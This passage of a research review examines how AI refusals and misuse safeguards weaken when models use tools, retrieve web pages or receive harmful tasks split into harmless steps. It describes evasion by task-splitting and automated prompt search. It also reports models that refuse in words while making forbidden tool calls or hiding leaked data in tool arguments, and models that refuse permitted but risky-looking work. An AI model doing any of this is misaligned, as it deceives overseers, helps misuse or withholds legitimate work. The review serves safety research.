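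If an attacker asks an agent to plan how to divide a harmful task, the agent's context will contain the whole goal, and refusal training can act on it. To avoid this, the attacker must either plan the task unaided or use a capable model without safeguards. Attackers who can't plan the task themselves therefore face a real obstacle for now, but it shrinks as unguarded models improve. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a benchmark of divided tasks, found that agents refused the divided versions much less often than the whole ones.

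The step that helps an attacker most may still look dangerous after the task is divided. Jones and colleagues' method works only if the hard part is harmless. If an attacker mainly needs help with something that has few innocent uses, dividing the rest of the task achieves little, and a classifier that reads single steps may be enough. The sub-questions that GPT-5 left unanswered are consistent with this, although Brown and colleagues' figures don't show whether they mattered most.

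Severe harm may also require repeated, tailored help, which gives the developer more chances to detect it. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* assumes that an amateur would need hundreds of queries to get substantial help with a biological weapon. It proposes identity checks, human audits of the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and bans. Even if each harmful query has a 5% chance of reaching an auditor, the developer almost certainly catches a user who needs 100 such queries.

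Those figures make a harmful query fifty times likelier than an ordinary one to reach an auditor, far more than a factor of 1.5. If the steps looked entirely ordinary, each would have a 0.1% chance of being audited, and 100 of them would have only about a 10% chance of leading to even one audit, in which the auditor would see a harmless question. Redwood Research acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough, and with ten queries, a 5% audit rate would catch the user only 40% of the time. With agents, a monitor that reads only the user's messages also has far fewer chances to notice a harmful task than one that reads the tool calls.

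Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests takes the attacker time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring safeguards by how long they take to evade, including time lost to account bans, and comparing this with how long would-be attackers are willing to persist. Testers may send any input that helps them fulfil a harmful request, so they can split tasks too. The hours they spend planning a split, repairing parts that don't fit and replacing banned accounts would count in the safeguard's favour. For an amateur, these hours could exceed the time the model saves.

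## Experiments that pose the same request in chat and with tools

An attacker could skip the planning needed to split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts if a model that refuses a request in chat would carry it out once it had tools. A classifier that reads only the model's written answer would also find nothing to block if the model wrote that it can't help but made the harmful tool call anyway.

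### Early tests

AgentHarm, a benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), pairs harmful requests with the tools needed to carry them out. It records how often a model refuses and how much of the harmful task it completes. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) point out that if a model refuses half the time and completes half the tasks, these two numbers don't show whether it refused some requests and obeyed the rest, or refused and obeyed in the same runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes refused after they had already used several tools.

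In 2024, Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts, however, so the result reflects the rewording as well as the browser. Also in 2024, Wu and colleagues forced models to respond through function calls and got past their refusals more than 90% of the time. All of these models are now old, and these early tests don't separate the effect of tools from the effect of an attack.

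### A refusal and a forbidden action in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests in six regulated fields such as clinical trials, finance and IT operations. The user typically asked for records that the rules put off limits, and most prompts added a jailbreak. The mock tools returned invented data. Under fixed scoring rules, a run counted as a gap between words and actions if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message refused without revealing private data.

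Every run had tools, so the experiment compares what a model wrote with what it did, not chat with tool use. Under a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Claude attempted a forbidden call in 20% of runs and the other five models in 67% to 79%. Claude's rate was lower mostly because it used no tools in 74% of runs. In runs where a model used any tool, each of the six attempted a forbidden call at least three quarters of the time. These rates are similar partly because the scoring counted any call to a data tool as forbidden in four of the six fields.

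When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. A system prompt with safety reminders lowered this share to between 1% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. The reminders also increased the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points, so they changed what models did as well as what they wrote. Still, 219 runs with reminders, about 5% of the total, combined a refusal with a forbidden call.

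Some of those runs are less alarming than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which the model writes after the tools have responded. A model that queries patient records, finds private data and then declines to pass it on gets the same score as a model that claims to refuse while doing what the user wanted. The late refusal may have protected the data if the user only wanted to read it, but it came too late if the user wanted to export a file or change a record.

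Other runs show why a safeguard can't check only the written answer. GPT-5.2 sometimes put "[REDACTED]" in its message while the real values, such as social security numbers, were in the arguments of its tool calls. In one run, Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop the user if necessary. A separate policy check blocked the calls. Across the experiment, such checks reduced leaks of private data but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls.

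Cartagena and Teixeira identified refusals by matching set phrases, which is cruder than having a person or a model read each message. When they checked a subset with a language model, the two methods agreed 97% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were refusals that the phrases had missed. Phrase matching therefore probably understates the gap.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) avoided the problem of late refusals by looking at a single turn. They gave seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests. In 33.6% of these fetches, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn, before it had received the page, so the refusal can't have been a reaction to what the tool returned. This share ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B to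 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

Fetching a page does no damage by itself, and how the page affects the answer is a separate question. A model can also give harmful answers without fetching anything. Mistral-7B rarely used the tool for harmful requests, but when it didn't use the tool, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. Only two of the other six models gave harmful answers more often, yet a test that counted only harmful answers after a tool call would have rated Mistral-7B the safest of the seven.

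### Matched requests and conditioned divergence

Measuring refusal transfer directly requires giving a model the same request with and without tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavior Beyond Text*, using 2,304 prompts in matched triples. Each triple presents a request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Half the triples are harmful, which gives 384 harmful requests to compare, and the rest are benign.

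The requests cover finance, healthcare, education and law, with five tools in each field. Each of the 20 tools has one rule defining a forbidden action. For example, a call may trigger a rule if it requests protected health information or leaves out a required approval. Some rules match keywords such as "bypass", but they flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the chat replies were refusals, and a second model agreed on 97.4% of a sample. The tools never ran, so Gupta and colleagues scored the calls as written.

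A model that seldom refuses in chat has few refusals to lose. Gupta and colleagues therefore count only the requests that a model did refuse in chat, and ask how many led to an unsafe call once it had tools. They call the result conditioned divergence:

$$\Delta_m = \frac{|\{t \in \mathcal{T}_R : \text{unsafe}_m(t)\}|}{|\mathcal{T}_R|}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_R$ is the set of triples whose chat version the model refused, and $m$ is the version with tools, either normal or pressured. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is $150/289 \approx 52\%$.

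The table gives this figure for all five models. Its last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model made an unsafe call on requests it had *not* refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
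| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat. Refusals therefore seem to transfer to tool use to some extent, but the difference is small for Qwen. Even that difference may come partly from the requests themselves, since a model is more likely to refuse a blatantly unsafe request in any setting.

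A low rate of unsafe calls doesn't necessarily mean that a model chooses its actions well. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used its tools on just 40% of the benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Llama's rate of unsafe calls is less certain than the other models' rates. It was 29% in the main comparison but between 45% and 61% in later experiments with samples of the harmful prompts. If those samples were random, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

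Pressure increased divergence less than the tools did. It raised Qwen's divergence from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, left Llama's and Command R's unchanged, and slightly lowered Gemma's. Safety reminders in the system prompt had a larger effect on some models. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

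The main weakness of the design is that the wording changes along with the setting. The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the tool prompts tell the model to use a particular one, so the divergence includes any effect of the new wording. The comparison also lacks a baseline for how often a model that refuses one chat prompt would comply with a reworded chat prompt. *OpenSafeIntent* found that minor rewording can flip a model's behaviour, so that rate is probably not zero, and some of Qwen's 52% might appear without any tools.

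### Keeping the request the same

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, controlled the wording more tightly by taking harmful requests from AgentHarm and changing only the instructions and tools around them. They tested eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on each request under four conditions: in ordinary chat, with a system prompt written for agents, with the tools visible but an instruction to answer in English, and with an instruction to make the tool call.

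Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop in refusals. It refused 94% of the harmful requests in chat and 96% with the agent prompt but no tools. With the tools visible, its refusal rate fell to 55%, although the instructions still told it to answer in English. When the instructions told it to make the call, it refused only 10%. All eight models refused less often when told to make the call than in chat, with drops ranging from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

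The agent-style system prompt had little consistent effect, so telling a model that it is an agent doesn't seem to be the problem. Refusal rates in chat were also a poor guide to refusal rates with tools. In chat, Qwen3-32B refused about 97% of harmful requests and gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all of them. With tools and an instruction to act, Qwen3-32B refused 30% and gpt-oss-20b refused 79%, a much larger gap than their chat results showed.

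Some of the measured drop may come from the scoring. In chat, Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether an answer complied. Once tools were visible, they checked whether the model had called the harmful function. Because the scoring changed when the tools appeared, the effect of merely seeing the tools is uncertain. Only a very inaccurate judge could produce a change from 10% to 94%, but the switch in scoring could account for much of the smaller changes. Together with the matched triples, the results make it likely that tools weaken refusals in many open models, though the size of the effect varies greatly.

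### What changes inside the model

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' activations, which probes also read. They averaged the activations for harmful chat prompts, did the same for benign ones, and took the difference:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

They call $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction, because Arditi and colleagues had found that such a direction could control whether a chat model refuses. Projecting the activations for a new prompt onto $\hat{r}$ gives a number, the strength of the refusal signal just before the model starts to write.

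The average signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. Within every model, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

To test whether the weakened signal caused unsafe calls or only predicted them, Gupta and colleagues reset the signal in each prompt with tools to its value in the matching chat prompt. If the weakened signal were the whole explanation, most unsafe calls should have disappeared. In Qwen, about 150 of 300 harmful prompts had led to an unsafe call, and the reset prevented roughly 36 of those calls. In most of the 36 cases, Qwen stopped calling a tool at all. When it still made a call, the call was unsafe 89% of the time. The reset prevented 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in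 Mistral and 34% in Command R. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls, and nearly all of the improvement came from not calling tools.

Strengthening the signal further was no better as a safeguard. In Mistral and Llama, an increase large enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of tool use on benign requests. A smaller increase did help Mistral, reducing unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without reducing benign tool use. The signal appears to affect whether a model calls tools much more than how safely it uses them.

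$\hat{r}$ also may not represent refusal in every model. Removing it in chat made Command R refuse much less, as expected, but raised Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts from 78% to 94%. The direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with benign ones, and those prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses them.

Rodríguez and colleagues built a direction in the same way but called it the harm direction, and used it to test whether models still detect harm when they have tools. In the eight models they tested, a direction learned from chat could still distinguish harmful from benign requests with tools present, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. But at the same value along the harm direction, a model was less likely to refuse with tools than in chat, especially when the value was low.

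This makes a weakened signal seem less likely to be the central problem. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that adding tools shifted activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions, so the drop that Gupta and colleagues measured might partly be a side effect of a general change in the activations. Neither group can say which stage of training created the difference. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could, so models that reason at length before acting may behave differently.

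Because harm remains readable in a model's activations, a probe trained on chat might still work when the model decides whether to call a tool, even if the model's own refusals fail there. However, these tests cover only the first decision after a request, not later steps in a long run.

Refusals with tools were also easier to overcome. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model had refused both in chat and with tools, then ran an automated search of up to 40 steps for altered prompts that would make the model comply. For Llama-3.1-70B, the search overcame every refusal with tools and none in chat. For the two Gemma models, it overcame 20% and 25% of refusals with tools and none in chat. Ministral-3-8B's refusals were easy to overcome in both settings.

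### Whether refusal training reaches tool calls

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing text and choosing tools are partly separate processes inside a model, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. If the two processes were completely separate, teaching a model to refuse in words would not affect its tool calls.

Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data included no tool calls, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. In three models, the training clearly carried over to tool use. The share of harmful requests for which the model fetched a page fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, while all three still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

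The other four results were poor. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones, Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool even for harmless requests. Each model had only one training run, so it is unclear whether this kind of training doesn't work on these four or just needed different settings. Still, the three successes rule out complete separation, at least in those models.

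Harm had also affected the untrained models' behaviour. They fetched the same pages for 95% to 100% of harmless requests to summarise them. Nawal and colleagues then replaced parts of the harmful requests with neutral wording. Changing what the user wanted done affected fetching by an average of 19 percentage points, while changing the topic affected it by 8. The order was the same for three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), which fetched pages for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests and 93% to 99% of the harmless ones. Safety warnings in the system prompt or the tool's description helped the open models somewhat, but with both warnings in place they still fetched pages for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

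### Running code

Most of the tools in these experiments look things up or change records, but a command line gives an agent many more ways to do damage. RedCode (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this risk, tested whether agents would run risky Python and shell code. Agents refused dangerous operations on the operating system more often than they refused to run faulty code. They refused less often when the request described a risky operation in ordinary language than when it contained the code, even though they could run code in both cases.

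The IT-operations tasks in *Mind the GAP* come close to this setting because the tools could read configuration files and passwords. These tasks were among the hardest for every model except GPT-5.2. With a neutral system prompt, the six models avoided forbidden calls in an average of 21% of runs on these tasks. Claude avoided them in 49% of runs, compared with 98% on employment records.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes newer models' safety scores for cybersecurity requests in chat and in two kinds of simulated agent environment. GPT-6 Astra behaved safely in 97.0% of the chat cases, and in 99.2% and 99.7% of cases in the two agent environments. The older GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 92.8% in chat, and 97.5% and 96.3% as an agent. All six models OpenAI compared scored higher as agents than in chat, the opposite of what the studies of open models would suggest.

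The requests in the two settings appear to be different, so these scores don't measure how well refusals carry over from chat to tool use. The chat cases come from real use and the agent cases are wholly or partly synthetic, so the agent cases may be easier. But scores above 99% would be very surprising if tools had weakened Astra's refusals as much as they weakened Llama-3.1-8B's.

### How far the results apply to current models

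OpenAI also tested Astra on difficult agent tasks outside cybersecurity, including conversations in which the model could act through connected services. It scored the model's actions as well as its final reply. OpenAI reports that Astra recognised harm and avoided harmful actions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in these tasks, for example on requests to plan a violent attack or commit fraud. Independent tests are valuable because a developer testing its own model, despite having more access than outsiders, has less reason to look for embarrassing results.

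*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests several recent models on tasks that each come in four versions using the same tools: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. The routine-looking version disguises the user's harmful aim, so the agent may have to infer from what it finds during the task that it should stop. Judge models then scored the full record of each run and the state it left behind.

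GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 99.9%. Smaller open models did worse, with Granite-3.3-8B at 71.6%, but size doesn't explain everything, since the open model Qwen3.8-27B reached 97.4%. Yang and colleagues didn't pose the same requests in chat, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took so few unsafe actions that there is little room for a large drop in safety from chat to tool use on these tasks. Qwen3-14B's 52% therefore shouldn't be applied to the leading commercial models of late 2026. The results don't show how those models fare against a determined attacker, because Yang and colleagues disguised the harmful aim but didn't keep adapting their prompts until something worked.

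The safe models also refused or left unfinished many permitted tasks that looked risky. GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 40.4%. Some of these failures may have been ordinary mistakes, but a comparison between two versions of Qwen3.8-27B suggests that refusals caused many of them. An "uncensored" version completed 90.2% of these tasks, against 37.1% for the standard version, but its safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine was 66.4%, down from 97.4%. In this model, then, the tendency to refuse carries over to tool use, where it stops much legitimate work along with the harmful work.

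Some of that lost work may be recoverable. Yang and colleagues added a small model that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, based on the run so far. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, completion of permitted tasks that looked risky rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine rose by 5.4 points.

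## Experiments on what web retrieval does to a model's answers

Most of the experiments with matched requests stopped at the tool call, so they didn't test retrieval, in which a model answers with fetched text in its context. Retrieval usually makes answers more accurate, but several groups have found that it also makes some models more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Models with and without retrieval

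In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models. Each model answered the same prompts on its own, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the web. A grading model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer answers.

On SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, the five models refused an average of 84% of tasks without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with the web. Their average safety score fell from 4.5 without retrieval to 4.0 with Wikipedia and 3.8 with the web. The drop was larger on a test of social stereotypes, where the average score fell from 4.4 to 3.1 with Wikipedia alone. On harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference for the one model tested.

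Yu and colleagues also tested "uncensored" versions of the four open models, with their refusals removed and no retrieval. They write that agents built on the safety-trained models often behaved less safely than these versions. This was true of bias, where the Wikipedia agents scored worse in five of eight comparisons. But on the two tests of harmful requests, the Wikipedia agents scored better than the uncensored models in all eight comparisons, so retrieval had weakened the safety training but not eliminated its effect.

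To find the cause of the decline in safety, Yu and colleagues varied how much Llama-3.2-3B read and how well it searched. One agent read a single article. Another ran four rounds of searches and took up to ten articles from each round. A third did the same with better search terms, which raised the share of needed articles among its top five results from 17% to 50%. Reading a single article caused most of the decline, and reading more made little further difference. Better searches often improved safety slightly.

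The researchers conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text changes a model's behaviour, perhaps because the model switches to summarising sources and no longer checks whether the request is harmful. But they never gave an agent an irrelevant article, and the agents had different instructions from the bare models, so the effect might come from the presence of text, its subject or the instructions. Safety reminders in the instructions restored all of Llama's lost refusals in one web agent on SafeArena, but none of Qwen's in another.

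### The same page, delivered in different ways

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these causes by holding the page fixed and changing how it reached the model. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page's relevance to the request and its stance, from opposing the harmful act to enabling it. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered the requests using saved copies of the pages. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance.

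| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| A relevant page pasted into the prompt, with the request | 2.47 |
| The request and a web address, so that the model fetched the page itself | 2.66 |
| A neutral request to fetch the page, then the harmful request in the next turn | 2.44 |
| The request and the address of an unrelated page | 1.72 |

Most of the increase in harm came from the page itself, which added 0.67 points when pasted into the prompt. Having the model fetch the page added another 0.19 points, but this additional harm disappeared when the model fetched the page before seeing the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, meaning that a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse afterwards. An extra turn of harmless conversation accounted for only about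 a third of the reduction in harm from fetching first. Fetching first also raised accuracy on trivia questions from 68.5% to 85%, so a product that imposed this order might lose little usefulness.

They summarise the rise in harm over the request alone as

$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma s$$

where $\alpha$ is the effect of a relevant page that opposes the request, $B$ is 1 if the model fetches the page in the same turn as the harmful request and 0 otherwise, and $s$ runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for an enabling one. Their averages give about 0.22 for $\beta$ and 0.66 for $\gamma$, which leaves about 0.23 for $\alpha$. The page's stance therefore matters about three times as much as the timing, although enabling pages may also differ from opposing ones in length or detail.

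Surprisingly, $\alpha$ is above zero. Models scored an average of 2.25 when they fetched pages that warned against the harmful act, compared with 1.80 with no page. The rise was statistically reliable in five of the eight models.

Unrelated pages had no such effect, but the prompt asked for an answer based on the page, so the model could decline because the page was unrelated. In another test that avoided this problem, six models fetched Wikipedia's article on bicycles and then received the harmful request in plain words, with no mention of the article. They averaged about 1.7, close to their score with no page. Fetching a page therefore doesn't seem to raise harm unless the page is relevant.

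The effects were much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, DeepSeek-V3's by 0.22, and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Nawal and colleagues exclude copyright requests from these figures because warning pages about copyright tend to discuss enforcement instead of the work the user asked for. On those requests, warning pages made four of the six models much less compliant. Commitment bias was reversed in DeepSeek-V3. All these models are old by late 2026.

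### Where the harmful content comes from

If a page only warns against something, the harmful details in a model's answer must come from somewhere else. Nawal and colleagues studied where these details came from, using cases in which a warning page had made the answers of two Qwen models more harmful. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the pages at about 2 and of the answers at more than 4. Nearly nine in ten three-word sequences in the answers didn't appear on the page, although that could also be true of a loose paraphrase.

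For a better comparison, the researchers removed each model's refusals and recorded what it wrote with no page. In 21 of 25 cases, the wording of the answer the model gave with a page was closer to that text than to the page. The researchers also replaced terms for the dangerous subject in the warning pages with neutral ones but kept the warnings. The probability that Qwen2.5-14B would begin with a refusal was 92% with no page, 30% with the original page and 81% with the rewritten one. The subject of the page therefore seems to prompt the model to use harmful knowledge it already has.

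An earlier study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), found a similar effect. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to a model's prompt. The researchers gave eleven models more than 5,000 harmful questions along with passages from Wikipedia. About 95% of the sets of passages contained no harmful answer. Even with those safe sets, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The models sometimes added their own knowledge despite instructions to use only the passages. They also sometimes repurposed passages, for example by turning text about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

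Retrieval has a much larger effect when the page contains the answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same subject that didn't contain it, and with random articles. Llama-3.1-8B gave the specific harmful information 6.4% of the time with no documents and 41.3% of the time with the article that contained it. Ministral-3-8B's rate rose from 26.0% to 90.7%.

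Articles on the same subject without the answer brought most models back to roughly their original level of harm, with Qwen2.5-7B the clear exception. This result agrees with the one for warning pages on the three models both studies tested, although the two seem to conflict overall. Warning pages clearly raised harm in Qwen2.5-7B but did not reliably do so in Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-3-12B. The claim that safe pages release a model's own harmful knowledge therefore holds for some models, including several from the Qwen family, but not for models in general.

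In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, models gave the safest answers when given random articles. This was partly because they had to answer from the documents alone and often declined because the documents lacked the information. Those refusals had little to do with safety, so such a model might well comply once it finds a better page.

### Retrieved text that causes refusals

Retrieval can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful passages into the documents that models received with harmless questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew. It refused most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law, and cybersecurity was among the fields where it refused least.

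These models, too, had to answer only from the documents, so some of the refusals may have meant only that the documents lacked the answer. The harmful passages were also blatant, such as instructions for making a bomb, and a doctor's search results would rarely look like that. Still, whether the model answered a harmless question depended partly on text the user hadn't written. The error seems to differ between models, since retrieved text made Llama refuse honest users and made some Qwen models comply with dishonest ones.

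### Research agents and their intermediate steps

A research agent plans its searches, reads many pages and combines what it finds in a report. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 313 harmful questions and compared their direct answers with the reports they wrote as research agents. Seven open models complied with at most 1% of the questions on their own but with 10% to 63% as research agents, as scored by a judge model. The compliance rate of GPT-5.4, a newer commercial model, rose from 0% to 10%.

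When Chen and colleagues took web access away from an agent built on the open model QwQ-32B, it complied about as often, so retrieval was not the main reason for its compliance. But a score for the report's technical detail and usefulness to the asker fell from 2.31 to 1.71. Giving the bare model a research role, web access and long examples raised compliance to 23%, compared with 42% for the full agent, so dividing the work into steps probably weakened refusals too.

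They then trained two linear probes on QwQ-32B's internal activations, one to detect that the model was going to refuse and the other to detect harmful content. Each was about 90% accurate on test examples. The refusal probe usually indicated a refusal when the model received a harmful question directly, but not when it received research tasks derived from the same question. Those tasks were worded differently from the question, so the difference may reflect the rewording as well as the research role.

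The harm probe's output was neutral while the model browsed, fluctuated while the model worked as a research assistant, and clearly indicated harm while the model wrote the report. Even then, the refusal probe did not indicate a refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues had found a similar gap with single tool calls. A monitor that reads activations might therefore detect a harmful report that the model goes on to write, but it might have little to detect while the agent is still browsing.

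### What selection and synthesis add to public information

One objection to these concerns is that stopping a model from repeating information already on the web protects nobody. This argument is strong when the information is on a single page. All the answers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* come from Wikipedia, and anyone who can find the right article can read it without a model's help.

The argument is weaker when the user needs help choosing among pages. Every price in the bicycle report was public too, yet the user still wanted someone to find the right retailers, discard the outdated pages and put the rest in one table. Someone without expertise in a dangerous subject may not know what to search for, or which of two conflicting pages to believe. QwQ-32B wrote less detailed reports without web access, which suggests that an agent's reading adds detail, at least on that scale. But the scale doesn't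 measure harm alone, because GPT-5.4 scored 1.69 without an agent even though the judge found no compliance.

When a model synthesizes web pages, it can also produce something that isn't on any of them. In one of Nawal and colleagues' cases, a guide to safely handling bomb threats led a model to write a threat. In another, a fact-checking article led a model to write a false encyclopedia passage, with citations that weren't in the article. The model presumably learned the underlying facts from public text during training, but a user who read only the retrieved page would not have had those facts and would still have had to write the passage.

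None of these experiments measured uplift, which would require comparing what people achieve with an agent to what similar people achieve with a search engine. The graders mostly scored how far an answer complied, without checking whether its instructions would work, so a confidently invented method could score as highly as a correct one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did check answers against a reference, but it was a public article. Selection and synthesis probably add most where the hard part is finding and combining information, as in fraud or profiling a private person, and less where it is getting materials or practical skill.

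### Whether a classifier should read tool results

A classifier that reads the page can get information that isn't in the user's message. The text "Summarise this page" is harmless whatever the page contains. An exchange classifier performed better when it saw the prompt alongside the answer, and there is a similar case for showing it the tool results.

Nawal and colleagues tested this idea with Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier. They took 577 pairs of harmful requests and relevant pages, and gave the classifier the request, the page, or both. They then replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page and list its main points. They also added 488 trivia questions with matching pages to check for false alarms.

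| Request | Flagged from the request alone | Flagged from the page alone | Flagged from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| Neutral request to summarise the same pages | 0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Trivia question | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

Adding the page made the classifier worse at judging openly harmful requests. Almost all the useful evidence was in the request, and a harmless-looking page sometimes outweighed it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reports a similar problem in several classifiers. Even one retrieved document changed many verdicts, and input classifiers usually missed more harmful requests as a result. A developer would therefore need to train a classifier on tool results before relying on it to classify them.

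The neutral requests are harder to interpret. Nawal and colleagues treat the 65% of pairs that passed as a gap in the defence. But a doctor, a journalist or a security analyst might ask for the same summary of the same page, and then the 35% that the classifier flagged would be false alarms. Nobody can tell from the request and the page which kind of user is asking. The perfect result on trivia doesn't help interpret these results, because people who ask trivia questions rarely need pages about weapons or malware.

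A filter that blocked pages based on their content alone would affect these professionals most. Llama Guard flagged 18.8% of the pages that argued *against* the harmful act, which are the pages a hospital's poison specialist or a fraud investigator needs. If an agent opened ten such pages and each had an independent 18.8% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would be $1 - 0.812^{10}$, or about 88%. For ten trivia pages, at 0.4% each, it would be about 4%. Flags on similar pages would tend to occur together, so the true gap may be smaller. Llama Guard flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled harm.

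*OR-Bench* (2024), a test of needless refusals, uses the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A chatbot can answer in general terms, but an agent researching the same question will open pages that describe the methods in detail. A strict page filter would stop the agent even though its research is legitimate.

Treating a flagged page as evidence makes more sense than treating it as grounds for blocking. The flag could send the run to a slower, better classifier, which would assess the request, the page and the answer together. The low-compute filter in Anthropic's cascade works the same way.

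The answer also needs checking, regardless of how the classifier labels the page. When Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard to check each answer with the harmful request but without the page, the share of harmful answers that got through fell from 46% to 5% for models that had fetched a page. However, the false positive rate for these models was 21% to 25%, compared with 7% to 9% for models with no page. Since every request in that test was harmful, these figures don't show how often the filter would block an honest researcher.

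## Tasks split into steps within one agent run

When a user asks one agent for every part of a harmful task, refusal training may lead the agent to refuse, and a monitor that reads the full run may detect the task. Experiments since 2025 have measured how often either safeguard works.

### How far refusals fall

In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) divided 50 harmful agent tasks, such as fraud and harassment, into steps that each seemed harmless. GPT-4o refused about half of the tasks when given them whole but only about 10% when they were divided, and it still completed a large share of the divided tasks.

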